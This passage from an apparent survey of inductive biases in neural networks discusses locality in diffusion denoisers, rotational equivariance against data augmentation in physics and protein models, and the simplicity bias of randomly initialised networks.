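Lukoianov and colleagues argue that locality as a whole comes from the images. Their starting point is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only multiplies pixel values by fixed numbers and adds them up. One can write any image as a sum of patterns of pixels that vary together across the collection. For ordinary photographs, these are close to the coarse and fine waves that explained the deep image prior. If a pattern has variance $\lambda^2$ across the collection, the filter keeps the fraction

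$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+\sigma^2}$$

of it. With noise of variance 1, it keeps 90% of a pattern with variance 9 and about 9% of one with variance 0.1.

This filter is not defined in terms of convolution, but it is still local on ordinary photographs because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. As the noise falls, all the fractions approach 1 and the filter leaves each pixel as it is, so the area that affects an output pixel shrinks to the pixel itself. This explains the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure. A limit set by the architecture cannot explain them, since the ResNet could have kept using areas 17 pixels wide until the end of denoising.

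Two experiments separate the accounts more directly. In one, Lukoianov and colleagues trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, which uses self-attention, on the same CIFAR-10 images. The output pixels of both networks depended on similar areas, which resembled those for the Wiener filter. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025) also reports that a variety of trained models share a local bias.

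In the other experiment, they kept the U-Net and changed the images. They added a letter W to every CIFAR-10 picture, in a random colour each time, and in one version they made it faint. Pixels along the W therefore varied together, even when they were far apart. When a U-Net was trained from scratch on these pictures, the area that affected an output pixel took the shape of a W. In the first section's terms, locality in a U-Net is therefore a preference that the data can override. The small ResNet would not show the same result, because it cannot link pixels that far apart in a single denoising step.

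Their third line of evidence is weaker. They replaced the fitted square patches with areas computed from the Wiener filter and predicted the pictures of a trained U-Net. On CIFAR-10, r-squared was 0.589, compared with 0.303 for Kamb and Ganguli's method and 0.408 for the Wiener filter alone. A second network with different starting weights reached 0.852. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, since the ideal denoiser, which is the same formula in both papers, scored −0.549 here and about 0.41 there. (This version of r-squared is negative when the errors exceed the variation.) The new method also needs a threshold for deciding which pixels count, and changing it moved r-squared on CIFAR-10 between 0.396 and 0.773 in the researchers' trials.

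### Replies in 2026

Levine and Weiss (2026) disagree with both accounts in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*. They trained several variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and started each from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times, so that larger areas can affect each output pixel, mostly copied the training images. Shrinking it only twice produced badly distorted faces. Using fewer filters blurred the faces, and wrapping the edges around instead of adding zeros produced pictures whose content was placed without regard to position.

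The images were the same throughout, so their statistics alone cannot explain the differences. Locality alone cannot either, because the last two variants have the same maximum area as the standard one. The effect of the extra shrinking step is harder to interpret, because such a step usually adds layers and weights, which could themselves make copying easier.

Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks, which have no built-in locality. A network with hidden layers of 1,000 units reproduced its 1,000 training images. Networks with 500 or 100 units produced new pictures, though with less detail, so a network can avoid copying without being local.

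They also proved that a purely linear denoiser, such as the Wiener filter, reproduces only the average of the training images and the correlations between their pixels. They trained one on faces and a second on images generated by the first. From the same noise, the two produced very similar pictures. This limits how well the filter can explain sharp, realistic images, but Lukoianov and colleagues' full method is not linear, because it averages real training pixels with weights that depend on the noisy picture.

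*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) treats the competing formulas as one family. Each formula compares the noisy picture with the training images on selected pixels, and earlier versions either counted a pixel fully or ignored it. Niedoba and colleagues let each pixel's weight vary continuously and fitted the weights to a trained network, which reduced the error for all three methods they tried. Lukoianov and colleagues had proved that varying the weights this way does not change the best denoiser under a fixed limit on which pixels it can use. The improvement therefore suggests that trained networks do not behave exactly like the best denoiser under any all-or-nothing limit on pixels.

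The training procedure can change locality too. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) starts from the view that locality comes mainly from the data, and uses masking during training to weaken the excessive correlations caused by having a limited number of images. Masking changes which pixels affect each other without changing the architecture or the image collection.

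## Built-in symmetry or more data: rigid bodies, molecules and proteins

Convolution makes a network equivariant to shifts. Molecules, proteins and falling objects also have a rotational symmetry: if a molecule turns, the forces on its atoms turn with it, and its energy stays the same. Write $g$ for a rotation and $f$ for the function that a network computes. The network is rotation-equivariant if

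$$f(gx)=g\,f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every rotation $g$, so that rotating the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then rotating the output.

Suppose a puck is on a flat table, and springs pull it towards the centre with a force of $-x$ when it is at position $x$. At (2, 0) the force is (−2, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise takes any $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-x_2,x_1)$, so it moves the puck to (0, 2). The force there is (0, −2), which is (−2, 0) after the same quarter turn.

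Now let a network with four weights predict the force:

$$f(x)=\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\r&s\end{pmatrix}x.$$

If the only training example has the puck at (2, 0), it determines that $p=-1$ and $r=0$ but does not determine $q$ or $s$. Gradient descent starting from zero never changes $q$ or $s$, so the trained network predicts zero force at (0, 2).

One remedy is to build the symmetry in. Requiring $f(gx)=g\,f(x)$ for the quarter turn forces $s=p$ and $q=-r$, which leaves two free weights, each used twice. The single example then determines the whole function. This is weight sharing again, with rotations in place of shifts. Another remedy, data augmentation, keeps all four weights free and adds a turned copy of the example, (0, 2) with force (0, −2). The copy fixes $q=0$ and $s=-1$. The last option is to wait for data with pucks in other directions.

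All three methods produce the same weights here. Augmentation requires as much prior knowledge as building in the symmetry, because the designer has to know which copies are valid. With augmentation, the designer puts that knowledge into the training data instead of the architecture.

### When augmentation gives exact symmetry

Training a large network on rotated copies usually makes its outputs only approximately equivariant. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) proved in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* that the symmetry becomes exact for Bayesian neural networks under certain conditions. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and its prediction is the average over all the networks that the distribution could produce.

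The proof starts from a property of many architectures. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, then

$$f(gx;\theta)=g\,f(x;g^{-1}\theta),$$

which means that rotating an image has the same effect as rotating the filters the other way and then rotating the output. Suppose the training set contains every example in every orientation. Then the weights $\theta$ and their rotated versions fit the data equally well. If the distribution starts out giving them equal probability, gradient descent has no reason to favour one over another, and the probabilities stay equal throughout training. Averaging both sides of the equation over such a distribution gives $F(gx)=g\,F(x)$ for the average prediction $F$.

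The guarantee applies to the average over the distribution of networks, not to any single network drawn from it. It requires a symmetric starting distribution and a suitable family of distributions, and the proof covers only finite sets of rotations. The learning rule also matters, because plain gradient descent preserves the symmetry but AdamW, a popular variant that rescales the update for each weight separately, does not.

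Dong and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 pictures of clothing, each in four orientations. With ordinary augmentation, 92.7% of the predictions matched the most common answer across the four orientations. They then trained a network a quarter as wide for 20 passes through the data, filled the full network with rotated copies of its filters, and continued training. Agreement rose to 96.6%, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.4%. Agreement stayed below 100% partly because one can average only a limited number of draws in practice.

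Averaging predictions over transformed copies of each test input can also help an ordinary network. In most settings tested in *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), networks trained with augmentation missed a target score of 0.80 at every training-set size tried, while equivariant networks reached it. The gap disappeared when the augmented networks also used this averaging, which makes any network equivariant but requires running it once per copy.

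### Colliding objects: the two approaches at growing scale

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, asked whether built-in symmetry still helps when data and computation are plentiful. They simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. The surface of each object is covered with triangles, and an average scene has about 5,470 of them. A network receives the positions of all the triangles at two moments and must predict their positions at a third. The task is exactly symmetric under rotations, shifts and reflections, provided the direction of gravity turns with the scene. The simulator produced 400,000 sequences of 96 time steps each.

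They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr), which has the same overall design but represents geometry with blocks of 16 numbers. Each block can represent a point, a direction or a rotation, and GATr uses only operations that keep these blocks equivariant. Both networks also had other knowledge built in: the order of the triangles did not affect them, half of their attention units operated only within one object, and their outputs always moved each object as a rigid whole. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of GATr's geometric structure in networks that already share other built-in structure.

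With practically unlimited data, they trained models of many sizes on budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. They then fitted the test error $L$ as a function of the number of weights $N$ and the number of triangles processed in training, $D$:

$$L_{\text{standard}}=\frac{1.27}{N^{0.909}}+\frac{0.202}{D^{0.379}},\qquad L_{\text{GATr}}=\frac{0.000282}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{469}{D^{0.734}}.$$

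For a fixed budget $C$, one can choose the best split between model size and training length. The lowest achievable error is then

$$L_{\text{standard}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{GATr}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

GATr's error was about half the standard transformer's at every budget tested. On the standard transformer's fitted curve, halving the error takes about 13 times as much computation. It is unclear whether GATr would keep this advantage at larger budgets. The fitted curves put the ratio of the errors at 2.3 for the smallest budget and 1.8 for the largest, and they would cross near $10^{27}$ operations if extended. But the 95% intervals for the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost completely, so the data are just as consistent with a constant ratio.

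The best use of extra computation also differed. According to the fits, with ten times as much computation, the standard transformer should be twice as large and train on five times as much data. GATr should be almost five times as large and train on twice as much data.

A second experiment fixed the compute budget at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of distinct training samples from roughly 370 to 37 million. GATr's lead over the standard transformer was widest on the small sets. Augmentation closed that gap when training repeated the same samples thousands of times, each time in a new orientation. When training used each sample only once, augmentation made no difference and GATr stayed ahead.

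All these budgets are measured in arithmetic operations, not hours. Two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, and GATr used the hardware inefficiently because it ran many small operations. Much of its 13-fold advantage could therefore disappear when measured in hours, unless better software recovers it. Brehmer and colleagues also tested only one task, and their largest runs took about a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models of 2024.

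### When training covers only some rotations

Augmentation works in these studies because the copies cover the whole range of rotations. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, examined what happens when they cover only part of it. An ordinary network learned to predict the next state of a small simulated world with exact rotational symmetry. Its training examples were randomly oriented within half a circle in two dimensions, or within turns of at most 90° about any axis in three (about 18% of all three-dimensional rotations). The network was then tested on the missing orientations.

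Wang varied the width of the network's layers from 64 to 1,024 units and the number of distinct scenes from 256 to 4,096. Every run lasted 2,000 training steps, and each figure comes from five runs. The equivariant network had about 3,500 weights, and the largest ordinary one had 313 times as many. The table gives the error on the missing orientations divided by the error on the covered ones.

| Network | 2D, 256 scenes | 2D, 4,096 scenes | 3D, 256 scenes | 3D, 4,096 scenes |
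|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, width 64 | 29.8 | 38.5 | 102.3 | 106.1 |
| Ordinary, width 256 | 22.5 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 59.2 |
| Ordinary, width 1,024 | 21.1 | 48.9 | 86.4 | 75.8 |
| Equivariant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither enlarging the ordinary network nor training it on more data brought the ratio of its error on missing orientations to its error on covered ones close to 1. In two dimensions, more scenes reduced both errors but raised the ratio, because the error on covered orientations fell faster.

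Wider coverage helped. In a related two-dimensional experiment, the ratio was 118.9 when the copies covered a quarter of the circle, 22.7 for half, 2.9 for three quarters and 1.06 for the full circle. In three dimensions, full coverage lowered it to 1.46.

The bottom row of the table follows from the definition of equivariance. If $y$ is the right answer for $x$, then $gy$ is the right answer for $gx$, and since rotations preserve lengths,

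$$\|f(gx)-gy\|=\|g\,f(x)-gy\|=\|f(x)-y\|.$$

Equivariance makes a network's error the same in every orientation, but does not guarantee that the error is small. In another of Wang's tests, the training data covered a quarter turn about one axis, and predicting no change would give an error of 1. On the orientations covered in training, an ordinary network with 7.4 times as many weights as the equivariant one had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.43 for the equivariant network. Over all rotations, the ordinary network's error rose to 3.15, while the equivariant network's stayed at 0.43.

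These experiments ran on a laptop, and Wang built the simulated worlds from the same kind of components as the equivariant network, which probably lowered that network's error. The results are better evidence about the ordinary network than about the equivariant one. Nothing in the ordinary network's training favours one way of extending its predictions to unseen orientations over another, which is the first section's counting argument applied to geometry.

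### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

The best-known case of a designer removing built-in symmetry involves proteins. Turning a protein changes its coordinates, although it is still the same molecule. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 handled this with a transformer that was equivariant to rotations and shifts. This transformer formed the structure module, the final part of the network, which predicts the atoms' positions. The module gave each amino acid its own frame of reference, consisting of a position and an orientation. Directions measured in that frame do not change when the whole protein turns.

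AlphaFold 3 replaced this module with a diffusion model like the image generators in the previous section, except that it generates atom positions instead of pixels. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) write in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the diffusion model works on raw coordinates "without rotational frames or any equivariant processing". During training, the software randomly rotates and shifts each structure, so the model learns the symmetry from augmented data.

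They gave two reasons for the change. In experiments with AlphaFold 2, removing most of the structure module's complexity had reduced accuracy only modestly. Frames designed for amino acids were also awkward to use for the DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules that AlphaFold 3 had to handle as well.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor on single proteins and on complexes of several proteins, so top accuracy does not require built-in rotation symmetry. But the redesign changed much else, and Abramson and colleagues did not report a comparison with an equivariant diffusion model, so the other changes may account for the whole gain. AlphaFold 3 also kept much built-in structure, including 48 blocks that update a separate entry for every pair of units in the molecule.

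Leaving the symmetry to training can create new problems. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, on a later model of the same type, points out a flaw in AlphaFold 3's training. The predicted and true structures are rotated into alignment before the error is measured, so a network can score almost perfectly while always returning its answer in one fixed orientation. But when the model generates a structure, each step blends the network's output with the current noisy atoms. If the two are oriented differently, the blend can be unlike anything in the training data. Boltz-1 aligns the two before blending them.

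### Forces between atoms

Networks that predict the forces between atoms are used in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Some of those in use, such as eSEN, have rotation equivariance built in, while others, such as Orb, do not. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four designs on 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once. They fitted the error to $F/C^{\gamma}$, where $C$ is again the computation used in training. A larger $\gamma$ means the error falls faster as $C$ grows.

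| Network | How it handles rotation | $\gamma$ | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Not built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Features that turn like arrows | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Features with finer directional detail than arrows | 0.403 | 60% |

The percentages follow from the exponents. Brehmer and colleagues found that equivariant networks had a roughly constant advantage, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage grows with the compute budget. This was true whether they measured compute in operations or in hours of training, which counters the usual complaint that equivariant networks are slow.

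The four networks differ in more than symmetry, though. GemNet-OC, for instance, passes messages that depend on four atoms at once, and the plain network got worse with depth while the others improved. Comparing versions of eSEN with each other avoids most of this problem, and there, raising the level of directional detail also raised the exponent. But every version of eSEN is equivariant, so this comparison shows the value of richer geometric features more than that of symmetry itself.

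The findings of Shen, Nowara and Maser (2025) in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* seem to conflict with this. They trained non-equivariant networks with augmentation on several molecular tasks and measured how much of the error came from imperfect symmetry. That share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, whatever the size of the model or dataset. They concluded that such networks may achieve a lower error than equivariant ones for the same computing time.

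The two findings are compatible if the widening gap comes from something other than leftover asymmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's own results suggest that it does. Averaging the plain network's predictions over rotated copies lowered its error by a constant factor without changing the exponent, and the benefit levelled off after a few copies. Adding five rotated copies of each molecule to the training error did not improve the exponent either, and took six times the computation. So a network can learn to respect rotational symmetry almost perfectly and still predict forces less well than an equivariant one. Equivariant layers may also make the rest of the task easier to learn, or these particular designs may be better for unrelated reasons. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

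### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued against building human knowledge into AI systems. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) summarises his argument that such knowledge brings short-term gains and is intellectually satisfying, but holds back the long-run progress that comes from scaling up general-purpose architectures. Applied to rotation, the argument needs four premises: that built-in symmetry helps at first, that general networks can learn the symmetry themselves, that the early advantage disappears with scale, and that the built-in symmetry eventually hinders progress.

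Few dispute that built-in symmetry helps at first. Brehmer and colleagues found that it helped most on the smallest datasets. In *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), building quarter-turn symmetry into an image classifier raised accuracy by an average of 10.26 percentage points when training started from scratch.

Shen and colleagues showed that general networks can also learn rotation quickly. However, the training data must cover the rotations, and Wang found no sign that a larger network or more data could make up for missing ones. In AlphaFold 3 and most of the other successful cases, engineers supplied this coverage by rotating the training examples, so the networks did not learn the symmetry unaided. These cases show that the symmetry need not be built into the architecture, but they don't show that the whole system can do without knowledge of it.

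Whether the advantage of built-in symmetry disappears with scale depends on the task. *Benefit of Structured Representations* reports that, for photographs, the gain shrank by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in training images. At that rate, it would reach zero at about 267,000 images. After initial training on ImageNet, the equivariant network was 2.84 points worse. For colliding objects, the advantage stayed roughly constant over a thousandfold range of budgets, and for forces between atoms it grew.

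Built-in symmetry can be inconvenient, as it was for AlphaFold 3, where frames designed for amino acids did not suit other molecules. It can also be wrong, as when Wang broke the symmetry of one simulated world by adding a force along a fixed direction. At the strongest setting, the equivariant network's error on the orientations it had trained on rose about 55-fold in two dimensions, while an ordinary network's barely changed. Photographs are a milder case because they have a right way up, so training on rotated street scenes is rarely useful.

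The best case for built-in structure starts from that difference. The rotational symmetry of an isolated molecule is a law of physics rather than a designer's guess, so more data will not contradict it. It takes one equation to state and applies to every molecule, and building it into a network guarantees the same error in every orientation, including those missing from the training data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also conclude that symmetry changes how hard the task is, which would make it more valuable at scale. If their exponents held at larger budgets, a plain network would fall further behind with every increase in computation, and the bitter lesson would be false for this problem. But they trained models that fit on a single graphics processor, and they did not include the method used for Orb, which trains a non-equivariant network first to remove noise from atomic structures and then to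 predict forces.

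## Untrained networks and the preference for simple functions

Convolution and rotational equivariance suit inputs laid out in space. A plain fully connected network has neither, and a large one can fit almost any set of training labels, even random ones. It still tends to generalise when the labels follow a pattern, so it must have some other inductive bias. Researchers can look for that bias without training the network, by setting its weights at random, checking which function it computes, and repeating this many times.

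Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this on a very small problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations. Their network takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have $2^7=128$ possible combinations, so each function of them corresponds to a string of 128 zeros and ones, one answer per combination. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3.4\times10^{38}$. The network has ten layers of 40 units and can compute any of them with the right weights.

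### Which functions come up

The prior over functions, $P(f)$, is the probability that the network computes the function $f$ when its weights are random. Mingard and colleagues estimated it by drawing $10^8$ sets of weights and counting how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, so few draws would almost certainly all give different functions.

In practice some functions come up again and again. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had already found this in a network with two hidden layers, using up to $10^{10}$ draws. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to

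$$\frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

The most common function therefore comes up in about 1.1% of draws, and the tenth most common in about 0.11%. With no bias, every function would have a probability of $3\times10^{-39}$. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because probabilities far below $10^{-10}$ cannot be measured with $10^{10}$ draws.

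The common functions turn out to be simple ones. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so both groups used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind zip files. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece is as short as possible without repeating a run of symbols that began at an earlier position. Here are two strings of 16 symbols with the cuts marked:

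$$0\,|\,1\,|\,01010101010101$$
$$0\,|\,1\,|\,10\,|\,001\,|\,0111\,|\,10110$$

In the first string, everything after the second symbol repeats what began two places earlier, so it forms a single piece. New runs keep appearing in the second string, so it needs six pieces. Each string also describes a function of four yes-or-no inputs. The first function just returns the last input, while the second follows no obvious rule. The complexity $K(f)$ is essentially the number of pieces, scaled to resemble a length in bits.

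The result does not depend only on Lempel-Ziv complexity, which misses some kinds of regularity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the size of the smallest logical formula that expresses it, and with how little its output changes when its inputs change.

### Why a common function has to be simple

A counting argument explains part of this. Suppose a function comes up with probability 1/1,024. At most 1,024 functions can be that common, because probabilities add up to 1. Anyone who has the network can in principle list them, and a ten-bit number then picks out the right one. So the function has a description of about ten bits plus a constant $c$, which covers the description of the network and the instructions for making the list. In general, $K(f)\le\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}+c$, or

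$$P(f)\le 2^{-K(f)+c}.$$

For strings of only 128 bits, the constant could be larger than everything else in the formula. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used the form $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function, and found that it fit their measurements well.

The argument gives only an upper limit. A network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy this limit, so the argument does not prove that any bias exists. It implies that if some functions are much more common than the rest, they must be simple.

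### Two exponentials that cancel

A preference for simple functions is not enough for good generalisation, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of strings with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, since each extra bit of description doubles the number of things one can describe. The total probability of all functions of complexity $K$ is this number multiplied by the probability of each:

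$$P(K)\approx 2^K\times P(f).$$

If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If $P(f)$ falls even slightly more slowly, the function is more likely to be complex than simple. The table shows the totals for three priors, each scaled so that the total at $K=20$ is 1.

| Complexity $K$ | Number of functions | Total if $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$ | Total if it falls as $2^{-0.8K}$ | Total with no bias |
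|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10^6$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | $10^{18}$ | 1 | 256 | $10^{12}$ |
| 120 | $10^{36}$ | 1 | 1 million | $10^{30}$ |

The fourth column still reflects an enormous preference for simple functions. Any one function with $K=20$ is about $10^{24}$ times as likely as any one with $K=120$, but there are $10^{30}$ times as many functions with $K=120$.

Mingard and colleagues found that $P(K)$ was nearly flat for their network with ordinary random weights, as in the third column. They call the cancellation exact, which is a strong claim given that their measure of complexity is approximate and $10^8$ draws can reach only a small fraction of the functions. The flatness is still striking, because nobody designed the network to have it.

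### Weakening the preference

In earlier studies, researchers could not change the simplicity bias of their networks by much, so some other property might have been responsible for the good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues found a way to vary the bias using the activation function, the fixed operation that each unit applies to its sum. They used tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

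The spread of the random weights, $\sigma_w$, controls how complex the typical function of an untrained tanh network is. When the weights are small, the units stay on the nearly straight middle part of the tanh curve, and similar inputs give similar outputs. When the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs, which physicists call the chaotic regime.

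They compared networks with $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_w=8$. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 cases until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 different sets of starting weights. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all $2^{64}$ (about 18 quintillion) functions that fit the training cases. It did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

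When the target function was simple, the network with $\sigma_w=1$ made far fewer mistakes than the one with $\sigma_w=8$. The $\sigma_w=1$ network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w=8$ network usually learned a more complex one. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

The network with $\sigma_w=8$ was still biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. As in the table's fourth column, this bias was too small to offset the number of complex functions.

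Another experiment put a cap on complexity. The learners had 100 training cases and could use only functions up to a chosen limit. For the unbiased learner, the error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and above that it rose in a straight line. Standard learning theory predicts this. If a learner picks among $N$ functions and fits $m$ examples perfectly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error is at most

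$$\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

Each extra bit of permitted complexity doubles $N$, which adds $\ln 2/100$, or about 0.7 percentage points, to the limit on the error.

Raising the cap made little difference for the network with $\sigma_w=1$, because it rarely found the more complex solutions that the higher cap allowed. In 10,000 runs it found no solution with a complexity above about 70, while the network with $\sigma_w=8$ found none below about 70. In the first section's terms, the cap is a restriction, and the $\sigma_w=1$ network's preference for simple functions was strong enough to make that restriction unnecessary.

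### Predicting what training finds

Increasing the spread of the starting weights also changes the conditions for gradient descent, so these comparisons alone cannot show that the prior causes the difference. A better test is whether the prior, measured without training, predicts which functions trained networks find.

Under Bayes' rule, the predicted probability of a function after training is zero if it gets any training example wrong, and otherwise proportional to its prior. Averaged over many training sets of size $m$, the probability that a function fits every example is about $(1-\epsilon)^m$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of all inputs on which it disagrees with the target. This probability is called the likelihood. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits about one training set in 850, while one that is wrong on a single input out of 128 fits more than half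 of them.

There are far too many functions to treat one by one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity:

$$P(K\mid m\text{ examples})\;\propto\;P(K)\times(1-\epsilon_K)^m.$$

For the second factor, they averaged over the five functions of complexity $K$ closest to the target. They then compared the prediction with the complexities that 1,000 trained networks reached, for three targets and several training set sizes. The prediction captured the main trends for both values of $\sigma_w$, and using one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference. When $P(K)$ is flat, the second factor almost entirely determines the prediction, so the data determine how complex the learned function will be. With $\sigma_w=8$, the prior favours complex functions, and it takes more data to overcome this.

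The test predicts how complex the learned function will be, but not which function it will be. It cannot predict performance on a new problem because the calculation requires knowing the target. It also does not rule out that gradient descent adds a smaller bias of its own, which the next section discusses.

### From seven inputs to images

Mingard and colleagues repeated parts of the study with fully connected tanh networks on MNIST digits (1,000 training images) and CIFAR-10 photographs (5,000). On both datasets, widening the spread of the starting weights or adding layers increased the error on new images, although every network fitted its training images perfectly.

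For the digits, they also estimated the prior from 20,000 random networks. They used a different measure of complexity, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the images. Raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2 made complex functions much more likely. When they deliberately mislabelled 25% or 50% of the training images, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had with seven inputs. The problem is too large to calculate the likelihoods, so these results match the theory but don't test its central prediction.

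According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one of the paper's referees called the seven-input network extremely unrealistic, suggested a title that mentioned only such networks, and thought the image results too weak to support the claims. Mingard and colleagues replied that they had deliberately kept the network small. They compared it to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet from which physicists have learned a great deal about real magnets. They added that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. The referee maintained the objection, while two others recommended publication.

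The reply handles the size of the network well, but not the size of the problem as well. Nobody can list all the possible functions of a photograph or a page of text, so we don't know whether the two exponentials cancel for inputs like these. But complex functions also outnumber simple ones when there are more than seven inputs, and any learner that can represent every function has to cope with that somehow. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that arise during training, beyond the one they measured.

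### Which components produce the bias

The answer to the question in the 2023 preprint's title, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, depends on the network's components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks with two inputs and computed the output at every point of a grid, producing a grey-scale picture for each network. A smooth picture represents a simple function, and one that looks like static represents a complex one. The researchers measured complexity by how much fine detail the picture contained, describing it first with waves and then with polynomials, and by how well Lempel-Ziv compressed it.

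The most important component was the activation function. Networks with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, produced simple functions almost without exception, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Part of the reason is that ReLU has no preferred scale. For any positive $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

so multiplying all the numbers entering a layer by $c$ makes its output larger but doesn't change the pattern. Tanh has no such property. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights.

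Two other common components also favoured simplicity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread, stopped large weights from raising complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the signal can partly bypass the layer, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of transformers do, raised complexity. The number of units per layer had no effect on it.

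Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference for simple functions to show that such a preference is not automatic. The network's weights directly set the strength of each wave in its output, with fine waves as likely as coarse ones. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it was practically useless for generalisation.

They also tried a task that suits complex functions. The network received whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to decide whether their sum, divided by $M$, left a remainder of at most $M/2$. With a smaller $M$, the answer alternates faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks generalised for $M=10$, but for $M=7$ and $M=4$ they fitted the training examples and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the signals. Others failed at every setting, so the right level of complexity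 helps but is not sufficient.

An untrained language model showed the same pattern. Teney and colleagues set the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at random, gave it one random token (a word or part of a word), and let it continue for 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive, as Goldblum and colleagues had reported earlier. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

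These findings fit those of Mingard and colleagues, whose tanh network lost its useful bias when they drew its weights from a wider distribution. They also limit the preference for simple functions to a family of designs. Engineers adopted those designs because they worked, and mostly gave other reasons for using them, such as stable training. If the preference for simplicity counts as knowledge about the world, part of that knowledge came from decades of trial and error on real data.

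### Tasks that suit a different bias

If engineers chose the usual components from experience, those components should suit the problems on which they were tested and might not suit others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by learning the activation function from data. They represented the function by its height at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to improve accuracy on examples that the inner loop had not used. Each round began with new random weights, so the function could not adapt to one particular set.

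On four standard image collections, the learned curves barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version of it, almost identical to the GELU function that many current networks use. For image classification, researchers seem to have already found a curve close to the best available by trial and error.

Other tasks gave different results:

- When the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, learned curves were clearly more accurate, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
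- On 16 real datasets in the form of tables, plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. Learned curves closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and for some of them ReLU was already close to it.
- On 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy. A single curve learned from all the tasks together averaged 61.5%.

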